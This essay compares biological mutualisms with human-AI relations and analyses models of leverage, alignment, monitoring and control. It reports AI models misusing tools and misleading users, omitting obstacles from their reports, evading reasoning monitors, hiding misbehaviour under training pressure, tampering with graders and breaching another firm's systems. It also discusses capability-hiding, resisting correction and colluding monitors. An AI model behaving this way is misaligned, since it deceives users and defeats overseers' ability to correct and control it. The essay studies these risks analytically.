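Sap-feeding insects can't easily stop needing amino acids, but they can replace the microbes that supply them. Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported in 2018 that several Japanese cicadas have no *Hodgkinia*, the inherited bacterium that has split into many lineages in other cicadas. These Japanese species instead house a fungus whose closest relatives are parasites that kill insects. Cyrille Conord and colleagues found evidence in 2008 that some weevils replaced a bacterium their ancestors had carried for roughly 100 million years. In the planthoppers with the smallest *Vidania* genomes, a newer bacterium probably took over much of *Vidania*'s work in the same way.

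A long partnership can even make replacement more likely, because a newcomer has many of the genes that an inherited bacterium has lost. The insect's need for the service does not change.

Plants have also replaced their fungi. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which supply plants mainly with phosphorus, have lived with seed plants and their ancestors for more than 350 million years. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) traced the partnership through an evolutionary tree of 3,736 plant species and estimated that plants had completely abandoned these fungi about 25 times. The loss lasted only where the plant had another source of nutrients. Pines switched to a different group of fungi more than 200 million years ago, while other plants became carnivores, parasitised their neighbours or grew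 dense clusters of fine roots.

Some plants have lost the old fungi and have no known substitute, but all of these losses happened within the past 30 million years. Werner and colleagues suggest that such plants usually die out or regain the fungi fairly soon, or that some have partners nobody has discovered.

Plants rarely keep both the old fungi and a substitute for long. Insects more often keep an old symbiont alongside a new one. Werner and colleagues think this may be because the two specialise in different services. An old partner is therefore safer when the newcomer provides a different service than when it provides the same one slightly better.

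The number of working animals also fell when machines replaced them. US farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors had taken over most of their work.

### The cell that lost its mitochondrion

The mitochondrion is the hardest test for shared fate, since nearly every complex cell dies without one. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut, and found none of the genes expected in a cell with a mitochondrion. Its relatives have reduced mitochondria, so its ancestors must have lost theirs.

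*Monocercomonoides* could lose its mitochondrion only once it no longer needed it for energy or for making iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work. It lives in the gut, where there is little oxygen, and gets its energy from reactions elsewhere in the cell. Other organisms that live without oxygen still keep a reduced mitochondrion, usually because it makes the clusters. *Monocercomonoides* makes them through a different pathway, using genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria. A relative that still has a reduced mitochondrion has the same pathway, which suggests that the pathway was in place before the mitochondrion was lost.

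The cell and its mitochondrion had depended on each other to survive for more than a billion years, but only because neither had an alternative. Once the cell had an alternative, it could survive without the mitochondrion, which could not live on its own.

### When the supplier cannot withhold the service

A stronger partner can still depend on its usual supplier for a service without needing the supplier's cooperation. The sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* eats an alga but keeps the alga's chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis, in its own gut cells. They can keep working there for months, although biologists dispute how much they feed the slug. The slug's eggs contain no chloroplasts, so each generation has to find the alga again. The slug needs this species of alga, but the alga cannot withhold its chloroplasts and gets nothing in return.

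A host may be able to keep its partner alive while giving it very little. If an alga could leave and have three surviving descendants, a host that allows it only two will tend to lose it. But if the alga cannot leave, its lineage persists as long as it averages at least one surviving descendant. The algae inside *Paramecium* may be in this position in good conditions, since they have lower fitness inside the host than in a flask.

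### How often mutualisms end

In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways mutualisms end. A partner can become a parasite, return to living alone or die out. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) adds switching to a new partner. *From friend to foe and back* describes yucca moth lineages that became parasites when they stopped pollinating yuccas but kept laying eggs in their flowers. Some fungi whose ancestors lived in lichens now live alone.

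*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* cites Sachs and Simms for the view that the breakdown of mutualism is "ever likely", because selection favours partners that give less. Megan Frederickson argued the opposite in her 2017 article "Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown", saying that theorists had overestimated how often partners' interests conflict and how easily cheats could destroy a partnership.

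The history of plants and their fungi can support either side. About 25 losses in more than 350 million years is very few, and in the reconstruction plants regained the fungi about ten times as readily as they lost them. Werner and colleagues also cite evidence that bacteria rarely stop being mutualists, and that when they do, they become free-living more often than parasitic. But about 8 per cent of the plant species in their sample belong to lineages that stably live without the fungi, and another 22 per cent to lineages that gain and lose them easily. The count of 25 is a minimum, since it leaves out plants that replaced one species of these fungi with another.

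Evolutionary trees of living species also miss partnerships that ended when both partners went extinct, so they make breakdown look rarer than it was. Field studies make it look more common, because they include temporary failures. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction*, many simulated partnerships were parasitic for a time before becoming stable mutualisms, while others went from parasitism to extinction. A biologist who observed only the parasitic period could not tell which outcome would follow.

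To settle the dispute, researchers would need to count how many partnerships ended per million years of partnership and identify the cause of each ending, for which the order of events matters most. If hosts usually acquired a substitute before their old partner declined, more partnerships would have ended because the host no longer needed its partner than because the partner cheated. If partners usually deteriorated first, the theorists whom Frederickson criticised would have the better case. Werner and colleagues found that plants sometimes gained the substitute first and sometimes lost the fungi first, and they could not rule out that harmful fungi had started some of the switches.

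Experiments could help by removing a need and then restoring it while measuring both partners. The Michigan experiment has so far only removed the need. Jen Lau, who worked on both clover studies, told LTER, a network of long-term ecological research sites, that it is unknown whether the rhizobia would become cooperative again if fertilising stopped.

Frederickson may be right that cheats seldom destroy a partnership whose partners still need each other. But the cicadas' bacteria, the acacias' ants and the mitochondrion of *Monocercomonoides* lost their places for reasons other than cheating, so her argument would offer little reassurance to a partner whose service had lost its value.

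### Which protections last

If the stronger partner stops needing the weaker, a protection lasts only if it does not depend on what the stronger partner gains.

| Protection of the weaker partner | If the service loses its value | If a substitute provides the service |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for good service | Shrink, though good suppliers may still get more than poor ones | Go to the substitute |
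| Partner fidelity feedback | Ends, because harm to the supplier no longer returns | Ends to the extent that the substitute makes up the loss |
| A predator's restraint towards its cleaner | Selection for it disappears | Selection for it weakens as other cleaners replace more of the service |
| The stronger partner's dependence | Lasts if it would still die without the weaker | Ends once substitutes cover everything it depends on |
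| Inheritance from parent to offspring | Still carries the symbiont, but does not stop hosts from losing it | The same |
| Manipulation of the host's reproduction | Lasts until the host evolves resistance | The same |
| Ability to live elsewhere | Lasts | Lasts |

A symbiont that brings no benefit can be protected if its host depends on it, as in Jeon's amoebae, or if it manipulates its host, as *Wolbachia* does in many insects. But hosts can evolve resistance to manipulation, as *Hypolimnas* butterflies did, or end their dependence by acquiring a substitute, as *Monocercomonoides* did.

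How long a protection lasts depends on whether the stronger partner can change its behaviour within its lifetime or only through evolution. An acacia can adjust its nectar and thorns as it grows, and ten years without browsers was enough to shrink its ants' colonies. An inherited response, such as a predator's inhibition against eating cleaners, fades only as fast as selection removes it. If legumes lose their sanctions this slowly, rhizobia may have time to adapt, and they can also live in the soil. Extra time would be of little use to *Buchnera*, which can't live outside its aphid host.

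## Whether being useful to AI could protect humans

A host can feed some of its symbionts and not others, and people now have similar control over AI systems. Developers choose which systems to train, copy and retire, while customers and investors choose which to pay for. AI systems also need people to make their chips and supply their electricity. But AI systems, for now the weaker side, can change faster than people, just as rhizobia can change faster than soybeans. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, estimate that 25 to 120 rounds of training and release fit into one human generation.

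The positions would reverse if AI could affect people's survival more than people could affect which AI systems keep running. People could not then count on AI's continued need for them to keep them safe, since clover rhizobia and acacia ants did worse when their partners needed them less. But unlike the bacteria and ants, people can see a reversal coming and shape AI before it happens.

### The case for relying on usefulness

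*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several versions of the hope that being useful to AI could protect humans, then argues against them. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages of research or look after ten patients in an hour, while a person can write one page or look after one patient. If the person spends ten hours looking after ten patients, the AI has a free hour to write 100 pages. The person's ten hours are then worth up to 100 pages, although the person could have written only ten. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in looking after patients. The better AI becomes at research, the more valuable the person's help with patients becomes.

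Smith noted an exception. If the land and energy that support the person for those ten hours could instead run an AI system for more than one hour, giving them to the AI would be more profitable.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. People would then always keep the host's position. The economist Robin Hanson relies instead on a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own even if nobody needed their work. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more by continuing to trade than by fighting. Their proposal excludes the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

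### Better off than what

A deal can be better than no deal and still leave someone worse off than if the other party had never appeared. Suppose a farmer earns 100 a year until a powerful neighbour arrives who could seize half the farm if the two fail to agree. The farmer should then accept a deal that leaves her 60, because she would get only 50 if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees her at least that 50, her disagreement point, but not the 100 she earned before, her no-interaction baseline. The same gap between disagreement point and baseline can make *Wolbachia* look valuable to hosts that it has harmed.

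This difference is central to Mohseni's argument, which has four premises (P1 to P4) and two conclusions (C1 and C2):

- P1: Mutualism between people and AI lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
- P2: People are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over it or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
- P3: As AI becomes more capable, people cease to have enough leverage.
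- C1: So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while AI stays sufficiently aligned.
- P4: AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned variants reliably face sanctions.
- C2: So, as AI becomes more capable, mutualism lasts only while misaligned variants reliably face sanctions.

Leverage is what AI would lose if people withheld their help or fought back. Alignment is how much weight AI's behaviour gives to people's wellbeing. Neither term implies anything about an AI system's inner life.

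P1 is a definition, and P2 and P4 are results of a mathematical model. P3 is an assumption about where the technology is heading, and both conclusions depend on it, so the forecast is less certain than the model's results. The argument also comes from a single preprint.

### When exchange is enough

The model divides one unit of resources, such as land and energy, between people and AI. It measures how well people do as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, which gives 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people can do as well with a fifth of them, because sx is still 1.

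With people's help, AI produces κ(1 − x) towards its own goals, where κ is its capability. Without their help, it keeps all the resources but produces only κθ. Here θ is its independence, which runs from 0 for an AI that can do nothing without people to 1 for an AI that loses nothing without them. An AI that gives no weight to people gains from cooperating only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

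Since people need a share above 0.2, both sides can gain only while θ is below 0.8. This assumes that people can keep working and maintain their institutions on a fifth of the resources or less. The table shows the most that an AI with a capability of 10 would leave people.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output without people | Largest share it would leave people | How well people do with that share, compared with before AI |
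|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 80% | 155% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 62% |
| 1 | 10 | None | 0% |

The limit is the same for an AI a thousand times as capable, because capability multiplies what it makes with people and what it makes alone by the same factor. Competition between AI systems to work with people would push the human share up towards the limit but not past it. Comparative advantage shows that people's help is worth something, so θ is below 1, but it doesn't remove the limit. People keep the share they need only if their help is worth more than that share.

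Below the limit, people may still do badly, because the table shows the most they could get. Suppose AI can produce nothing without people but can push them to the worst terms they will accept. Suppose also that people would do half as well as before AI if bargaining failed, and that 5 per cent of the resources is enough to keep them working. The AI then leaves them about 8 per cent of the resources, and they do half as well as before.

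Mohseni tried the model with 16,384 combinations of values. A division that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but without any alignment, bargaining led to such a division in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

People also have leverage if they can damage AI. If a failure to agree would destroy a fraction γ of AI's full output, the limit on the human share rises to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would then leave people a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. If they can destroy 3 units, that is 30 per cent of the output at a capability of 10, but only 3 per cent at a capability of 100. Such an arrangement would not be a mutualism, because AI would do better without people.

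### How much alignment would have to replace usefulness

An AI that loses nothing without people will leave them enough only if its behaviour gives weight to how they do. Let α be that weight, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to the AI's own goals. At a capability of 10, leaving people a fifth of the resources lowers the AI's output by 2 and raises people's payoff from 0 to 0.63. The AI gains by doing this only if

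α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 2

so α must be above about 0.76. At a capability of 100, the lost output is 20 and α must be above about 0.97. In general, with x_h for the share people need and b_H for their payoff before AI, α must exceed

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

These are minimums. If AI also has all the bargaining power, α must be above 0.84 at a capability of 10 and 0.98 at 100.

The exact figures depend on the units for each side's payoff, which are arbitrary. The more important result is that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever fixed units are chosen. This happens only if AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value AI gets from one more unit of resources keeps growing relative to what people get from it. When Mohseni reran the model without this premise, the median required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51 in the cases with high independence, strong AI bargaining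 power and a heavy loss for people if bargaining failed.

No one knows whether a powerful AI would keep wanting more resources. More resources would help with almost any open-ended goal. But some goals can be completed, like curing a particular disease, and an AI that has completed its goal may have little use for more land or energy.

Growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If the productivity of resources in human hands rose from 5 to 50 while AI's capability rose from 10 to 100, people would need only 2 per cent of the resources, and the required alignment would stay at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that productivity would keep rising with AI's capability for ever, because people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

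### Which variants spread

Even if developers built AI with enough alignment, it might not last. A variant that leaves people a fifth of its resources has a fifth less to spend on making more copies of itself. This is the same difficulty that a generous strain of bacteria faces in a host that treats all strains alike. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread whenever

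σq < x_a

where x_a is the share that aligned variants leave to people. Suppose that share is 0.2 and monitors remove half of a detected variant's resources. If they detect 30 per cent of misaligned variants, the expected sanction is 0.15 and misaligned variants spread. If they detect 60 per cent, it is 0.3 and misaligned variants die out.

The second case is less secure if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report misaligned variants. With these numbers, misaligned variants still die out if they start below a third of the population, but they take over if they start above a third. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

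One well-aligned AI cannot make up for others that are less aligned. If several AI systems care somewhat about people, each benefits when another provides for people, so those that care less leave the giving to those that care more, which then grow more slowly. If even one system with resources is less aligned than required, people's share eventually falls to or below what they need to live as well as they did before AI.

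Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected in 2025 to treating AI development as natural selection. They compare AI development to domestication, because developers choose which systems to keep and can select for obedience, much as breeders select for tameness. They accept that AI could become dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision and competed freely, as animals do when they go feral. Mohseni's model includes developers' choices as sanctions, so the disagreement is mostly about how well developers can detect misalignment and how long they will control which systems get copied.

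Lo and Zhao show that people's help can also favour alignment. In their model, all the AI systems in a lineage share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. People then choose which copies to restore. Helping people takes up a fraction c of a copy's resources, but a lineage in which some copies help is more likely to recover if people mainly restore those copies. When people offer nothing except restoration, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

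p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and release, and s is people's accuracy, the chance that they restore a copy that helped and pass over one that did not. The last term compares h_A, the lineage's ability to restore itself, with h_H, people's ability to restore it. The share must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a shared failure happens once in 50 rounds and helping takes up 5 per cent of a copy's resources. With perfect accuracy and no ability to restore itself, a lineage does best if 40 per cent of its copies help. The best share falls to 28 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and to zero below about 78 per cent accuracy. It also falls as the lineage becomes better able to restore itself. With perfect accuracy, it is 20 per cent if the lineage's ability to restore itself is a fifth of people's, and zero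 once that ability reaches about 41 per cent of people's.

Rewards in normal times can do more, making full alignment the best strategy when the extra reward covers what a copy gives up to help. In the example, this requires a reward of 6.25 per cent of a copy's normal earnings at 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy has the same role here as relatedness among symbionts, because it determines how much of the benefit returns to the helpers.

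Lo and Zhao find a weakness on the human side too. Checking AI systems takes effort, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so people who do the checking may lose out to those who leave it to others. Plants would have the same problem if punishing poor rhizobia left them worse off.

### When a developer holds a model back

OpenAI imposed a sanction of this kind in late September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because the model did not meet the company's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). In tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more prone to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

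OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

Cancelling the release did not necessarily end the model's lineage, because Origo notes that OpenAI can use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models. By contrast, a legume that starves a nodule reduces the number of descendants its bacteria leave. A developer can also retrain a system to behave differently instead of selecting against it, an option no plant has.

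The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes mixed results from OpenAI's safety report on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the earlier released version, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. These comparisons do not show whether it improved on the cancelled version.

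An AI that evades monitors lowers q, the chance of detecting a misaligned variant in Mohseni's rule. Peas are harder to fool than evaluators because they respond to the nitrogen they receive, which a bacterial strain cannot fake, while evaluators have to infer from an AI's behavior in a test what it would do elsewhere. Mohseni's model also implies that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect, every capable AI does better by hiding its ability, including aligned ones. Finding that an AI hides its ability would therefore not show whether it is misaligned.

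Under Mohseni's rule, a harsher penalty always helps. Lo and Zhao disagree, because a severe penalty can give an AI more reason to appear aligned or escape control than to comply. They cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which training a model strongly against misbehaviour visible in its reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Better detection therefore seems a safer way to strengthen sanctions than heavier penalties.

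### Whether AI will stop needing people

The strongest evidence that AI is becoming less dependent on people comes from research on AI itself. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined this level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

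Both facts show that AI can do much more intellectual work than before, but neither measures θ, the model's term for how much AI would still produce if people stopped cooperating altogether. An assistant that makes researchers more productive may make them more valuable. Data centres need electricity, cooling, repairs and, every few years, new chips. People still run the power stations, factories and mines that supply these, so an AI that could do all the research but none of this work would eventually stop running.

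P3 therefore depends on physical work as well as research. Mohseni expects that robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing would end AI's dependence on people, but also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that new tasks for people may keep appearing. If they are right, people could keep some leverage indefinitely, so Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as what AI can do.

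Low independence would not be enough on its own to protect people, because AI's bargaining power could rise first. Mohseni illustrates this by assuming that both rise together while resources become three times as productive in human hands. People then need a third of the resources to be no worse off. Exchange could in principle provide that until θ reaches 0.67, but it stops doing so when θ is about 0.34.

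AI's dependence on people can also weaken without any technical advance. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can restore only so many AI systems. As the systems multiply, each can expect less help and so gains less by earning it. The model also suggests that strong dependence gives people some protection. If AI cannot restore itself after failures, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, and AI cannot drive the human population to zero, though people could still be far worse off than before.

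Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence gradually, without a conflict. In their view, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people's labour and thinking. If AI supplies these instead, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. As a precedent, Mohseni cites research showing that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they rely little on their taxes. People could lose influence this way long before AI could do without them, because a government could stop needing most citizens' work while AI still needed engineers.

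### Whether AI would take what people have

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people are as well off when bargaining fails as they were before AI. People can live without AI, as rhizobia can live in the soil without a host plant, but only if people keep the land, food and energy they lived on before AI.

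Even without attacking humans, AI could deprive them of land, energy and materials by outbidding them. Mohseni thinks this is likely if AI's goals are insatiable. If they are not, Barnett's objection is strong, because people who want only a comfortable life would need few resources. The objection does not show that mutualism would last, since an AI that leaves people alone is not benefiting them, but it does weaken the argument that people would be harmed once mutualism ended.

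Mohseni's further reply is that many people also want to be able to correct AI. Suppose people give control a weight c and use it to correct AI with probability ρ. If AI has all the bargaining power and is otherwise certain to reach its goal, it accepts correction only if its alignment is at least

ρ / (ρ + c)

With c at 0.5, the alignment an AI needs to accept oversight is 0.17 if people would correct it 10 per cent of the time and 0.64 if they would correct it 90 per cent of the time. More effective oversight therefore requires more alignment. The requirement holds even if the AI's goals are limited, but it does not grow with capability, so it is much weaker than requiring near-perfect alignment.

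### Law and governance

Hanson hopes that law might protect people after AI stops needing them. Mohseni replies that someone must enforce the law. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's alignment, and if each AI is designed to obey it, that is itself a form of alignment. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI rights to trade and own property, but these would help only while trade with people was worth more to AI than breaking its agreements with them. Institutions could also make breaking agreements more damaging to AI, but this would work only while the damage stayed large relative to what AI could produce.

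LeCun's hope fails for a different reason. If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the more powerful party, and everyone else depends on how much weight those people give them.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about institutions. The paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI would develop together under rules that keep benefits flowing both ways and let people reverse or contest decisions. Its mathematical model combines these exchanges with penalties for conflict and a governance term that stabilises the relationship. In simulations, governed mutualism scored highly on an index of coexistence, with very little domination. Too little governance could lead to domination, and too much could suppress the freedom to develop.

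Chakraborty compares the effects of different amounts of governance, assuming each holds. The harder problem is whether governance would survive a large shift in power, because the weaker party would then be trying to govern the stronger. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that past control would give little protection. In the model, alignment that people establish by restricting AI gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people's help and rewards still favour it.

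## Proposals to tie human and AI survival together

Trade protects people only while AI needs what they supply. Some writers therefore propose making that need permanent by building AI so that neither side could survive without the other. Different proposals would make AI depend on inputs that only people can provide, merge people and AI into one body or mind, or have parents pass AI on to their children.

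### Whether only endosymbiosis lasts

The boldest proposal is *Why Humans and AI Must Co-evolve into a Single Organism*, an anonymous essay on the forum LessWrong. Its model is endosymbiosis, in which one partner lives inside the other, as mitochondria live inside our cells.

The essay compares five ways for people to live with very capable AI and argues that four are unstable. If people and AI are enemies, they fight until one side wins. If AI is a tool, firms that let it set its own goals outcompete firms that don't, so human control loosens. If people isolate AI and only take its advice, either it becomes much less useful or its advice ends up governing what they do. If AI rules, people have no leverage, and nothing stops it from discarding them. The essay concludes that the fifth arrangement, in which each side needs the other, is the only one where neither gains by breaking away.

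This is a plausible account of how people could lose control, but the same pressure acts on the partnership the essay recommends. A firm whose AI must wait for people is slower than one whose AI doesn't, so competition would also reward removing that dependence. The essay accepts that people would have to build the dependence early and defend it, which means something other than the dependence itself must keep it in place.

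The essay also claims that only endosymbiotic relationships have lasted in nature, which is false. Ants have farmed fungi in open gardens for about 66 million years. Cleaner wrasse and their clients can both swim away, yet the wrasse has been cleaning for long enough to evolve abilities suited to cleaning. Rhizobia live inside root cells, but each plant takes them up from the soil, and either partner can live without the other. Endosymbioses also end, as they did in the planthoppers that lost *Vidania* and the cell that lost its mitochondrion.

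These counterexamples give people little comfort, because predators spare cleaners for their future service, rhizobia do worse in fertilised soil, and ants eat their crop. The essay's claim could also be defended as covering only futures in which people remain agents, since the essay allows that rule by AI might be stable. But the mitochondrion is then a poor model. Most mitochondrial genes have either moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, so the most successful endosymbiosis resembles rule by AI more than the partnership the essay describes.

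The essay's second analogy is the animal body, where signals that damage cells provoke resistance, so central control lasts only if it keeps cells viable. But a body needs its tissues more than any one cell, and it routinely lets individual cells die.

### Software that can be copied, forked and moved

Aphids and *Buchnera* share a fate because four conditions hold:

- the two reproduce together;
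- few bacterial variants compete inside one aphid;
- neither partner can leave;
- neither has a substitute for the other.

The last condition failed for *Vidania* in some planthoppers.

A trained AI model is a file, which makes all four conditions hard to meet. Developers can copy it whether or not people have children. They can also fork it, changing a copy to make a separate version. Identical copies, like the single strain in a leafcutter's garden, have little reason to compete, but forks can differ in how much they give people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two imagined countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's every need, and the other puts less into them. Competition between them would favour the second.

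A model can also move between data centres, although the largest models need specialised chips. Because people cannot be copied or moved in this way, an arrangement that was hard to leave would bind them more tightly than it would bind the AI.

### Inputs that only people supply

The forum essay suggests several ways to make AI need people. One is to require cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems before any single AI can move money, launch weapons or run infrastructure. Models might also come to work much better with decades of private data from particular groups of people, and so lose ability if those people left. Training could require regular feedback from many people, who could veto the result.

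Each device has a different weakness. Human approval adds nothing to what AI can make, so AI needs it only where a bank or power station requires it. An AI that could build its own power stations would not have to ask. Private data are useful, but whoever copies them no longer needs the people they came from. A sea slug that keeps an alga's chloroplasts has the same advantage, since the alga cannot take them back. Feedback is the best of the three because people can stop giving it at any time. But developers already train models to predict human judgements and use the predictions in place of new ones, so these predictions could be a good enough substitute.

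Even an input that AI cannot do without may not protect the people who supply it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply it, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Suppose an AI produces 10 units with the input and 2 without it, and each group would have 1 unit without a deal. A single supplier could ask for almost 8. With two suppliers, each gains by undercutting the other until they ask for barely more than 1, even though the AI depends on the input just as much.

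A predator can turn from one Pederson's cleaner shrimp to another in the group, and AI could likewise turn from one person to another. People could avoid this by acting together, as a union does, or by controlling a chokepoint, meaning something AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. The usual candidates are advanced chips and data centres.

A chokepoint protects whoever controls it. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls the computing that AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until AI is nearly independent, even if AI gives no weight to people. If everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, they need AI to be well aligned much earlier to stay better off. People could then be better off on average while most were worse off. Mohseni concludes that control of computing is a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

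The result also applies to the essay's approval system. If any 3 of 1,000 overseers can approve an action, an AI can go to the three who demand the least. If all 1,000 must approve, none can undercut the others, but any one of them can block everything. A body that answers to the whole population would avoid both problems, though its members would still have to use their veto to protect people who don't have one.

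### Why a late promise is weak

AI could instead promise to go on treating people well after it stops needing them. Mohseni's model has two periods. At the end of the first, people can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI, and both sides then keep what they have. If people let the move continue, the two sides bargain again, with AI in a stronger position.

Suppose people now do 20 per cent better than before AI, and AI produces 10 units. If development continues, AI could leave people 50 per cent better off than before AI and still keep 80 units. But once AI is independent, the deal that is best for it would leave people 50 per cent worse off. People who foresee this will halt development, and both sides will miss a large gain. A promise of the better terms would solve the problem only if something still held AI to it after the shift in power.

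If AI can bind itself during the first period, people halt only when halting is best overall. The binding must hold even against an AI that may later outthink its enforcers. Waiting makes this harder, because AI will already be in the stronger position when the two sides negotiate the terms. Mohseni therefore recommends building binding devices while people can still halt.

Partial alignment can make a halt more likely. In the earlier example, an independent AI with a capability of 10 and all the bargaining power needed an alignment of 0.84 to leave people as well off as before AI. If a better first deal means that a halt would leave people 27 per cent above that level, they should continue only if the AI's alignment is at least 0.91. A moderately aligned AI may offer a good first deal but not be aligned enough to sustain it, which gives people more reason to stop after that deal.

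Some organisms, like *Buchnera*, are bound to their partners because they have lost abilities they need to live alone. An AI could bind itself in this way only by losing an ability that neither it nor anyone else could restore, and retraining or restoring an older copy could undo most losses in software.

### One body or one mind

Merging humans with AI appeals to people who think that separate parties will always have separate interests. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. Elon Musk has presented his company Neuralink's brain implants as a route to symbiosis with AI. In *Closer to One*, the forum writer amelia (2025) expects someone to build a superintelligence whatever others do, and suggests that it might digitise human minds and merge with them out of self-interest.

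An implant would put AI in a person's body without making the AI's survival depend on the person's. The software would probably be one copy of a model that also ran in data centres and in other people, so the model would lose only one user if the person died. The person, however, might come to rely on the implant for memory or speech and be unable to remove it safely. Jeon's amoebae came to need their bacteria in a similar way, but the amoebae and bacteria died together, whereas the model could continue without the person.

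Digitised minds would be easier to join to AI, but they would also be software. Others could copy, change or delete them, and AI could replace whatever they contributed. amelia's proposal would work only if the human part did something the rest of the system could not learn to do, and amelia does not specify what that would be.

It is also unclear when two connected things become one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual, even if it already had some properties of an evolutionary one. The distinction matters because a person could be bound to an AI for life and have no say in what it did, just as an aphid and its bacteria reproduce together without sharing a mind.

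### One inheritance

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new kind of individual, and selection acts on the whole. Single cells became multicellular bodies in this way, and two microbes became the complex cell.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) imagine a decentralised AI that coordinates people's memory, behaviour and decisions, while people provide reproduction, energy and bodies. They note that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect, because that cell came from two lineages that reproduced independently, while people made AI.

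*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs that the two biologists see: AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach, and people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide. These signs suggest that people are coming to depend on AI, but a shared fate would also require AI to depend on people.

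In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), Paul Rainey gives three routes by which something made within a lineage could become part of a new individual:

- **Persistent AI.** AI does not reproduce, but retraining preserves its improvements, and it changes which people do well. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. To come close to a transition, AI's persistence would have to be tied to human reproduction, for instance if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI.
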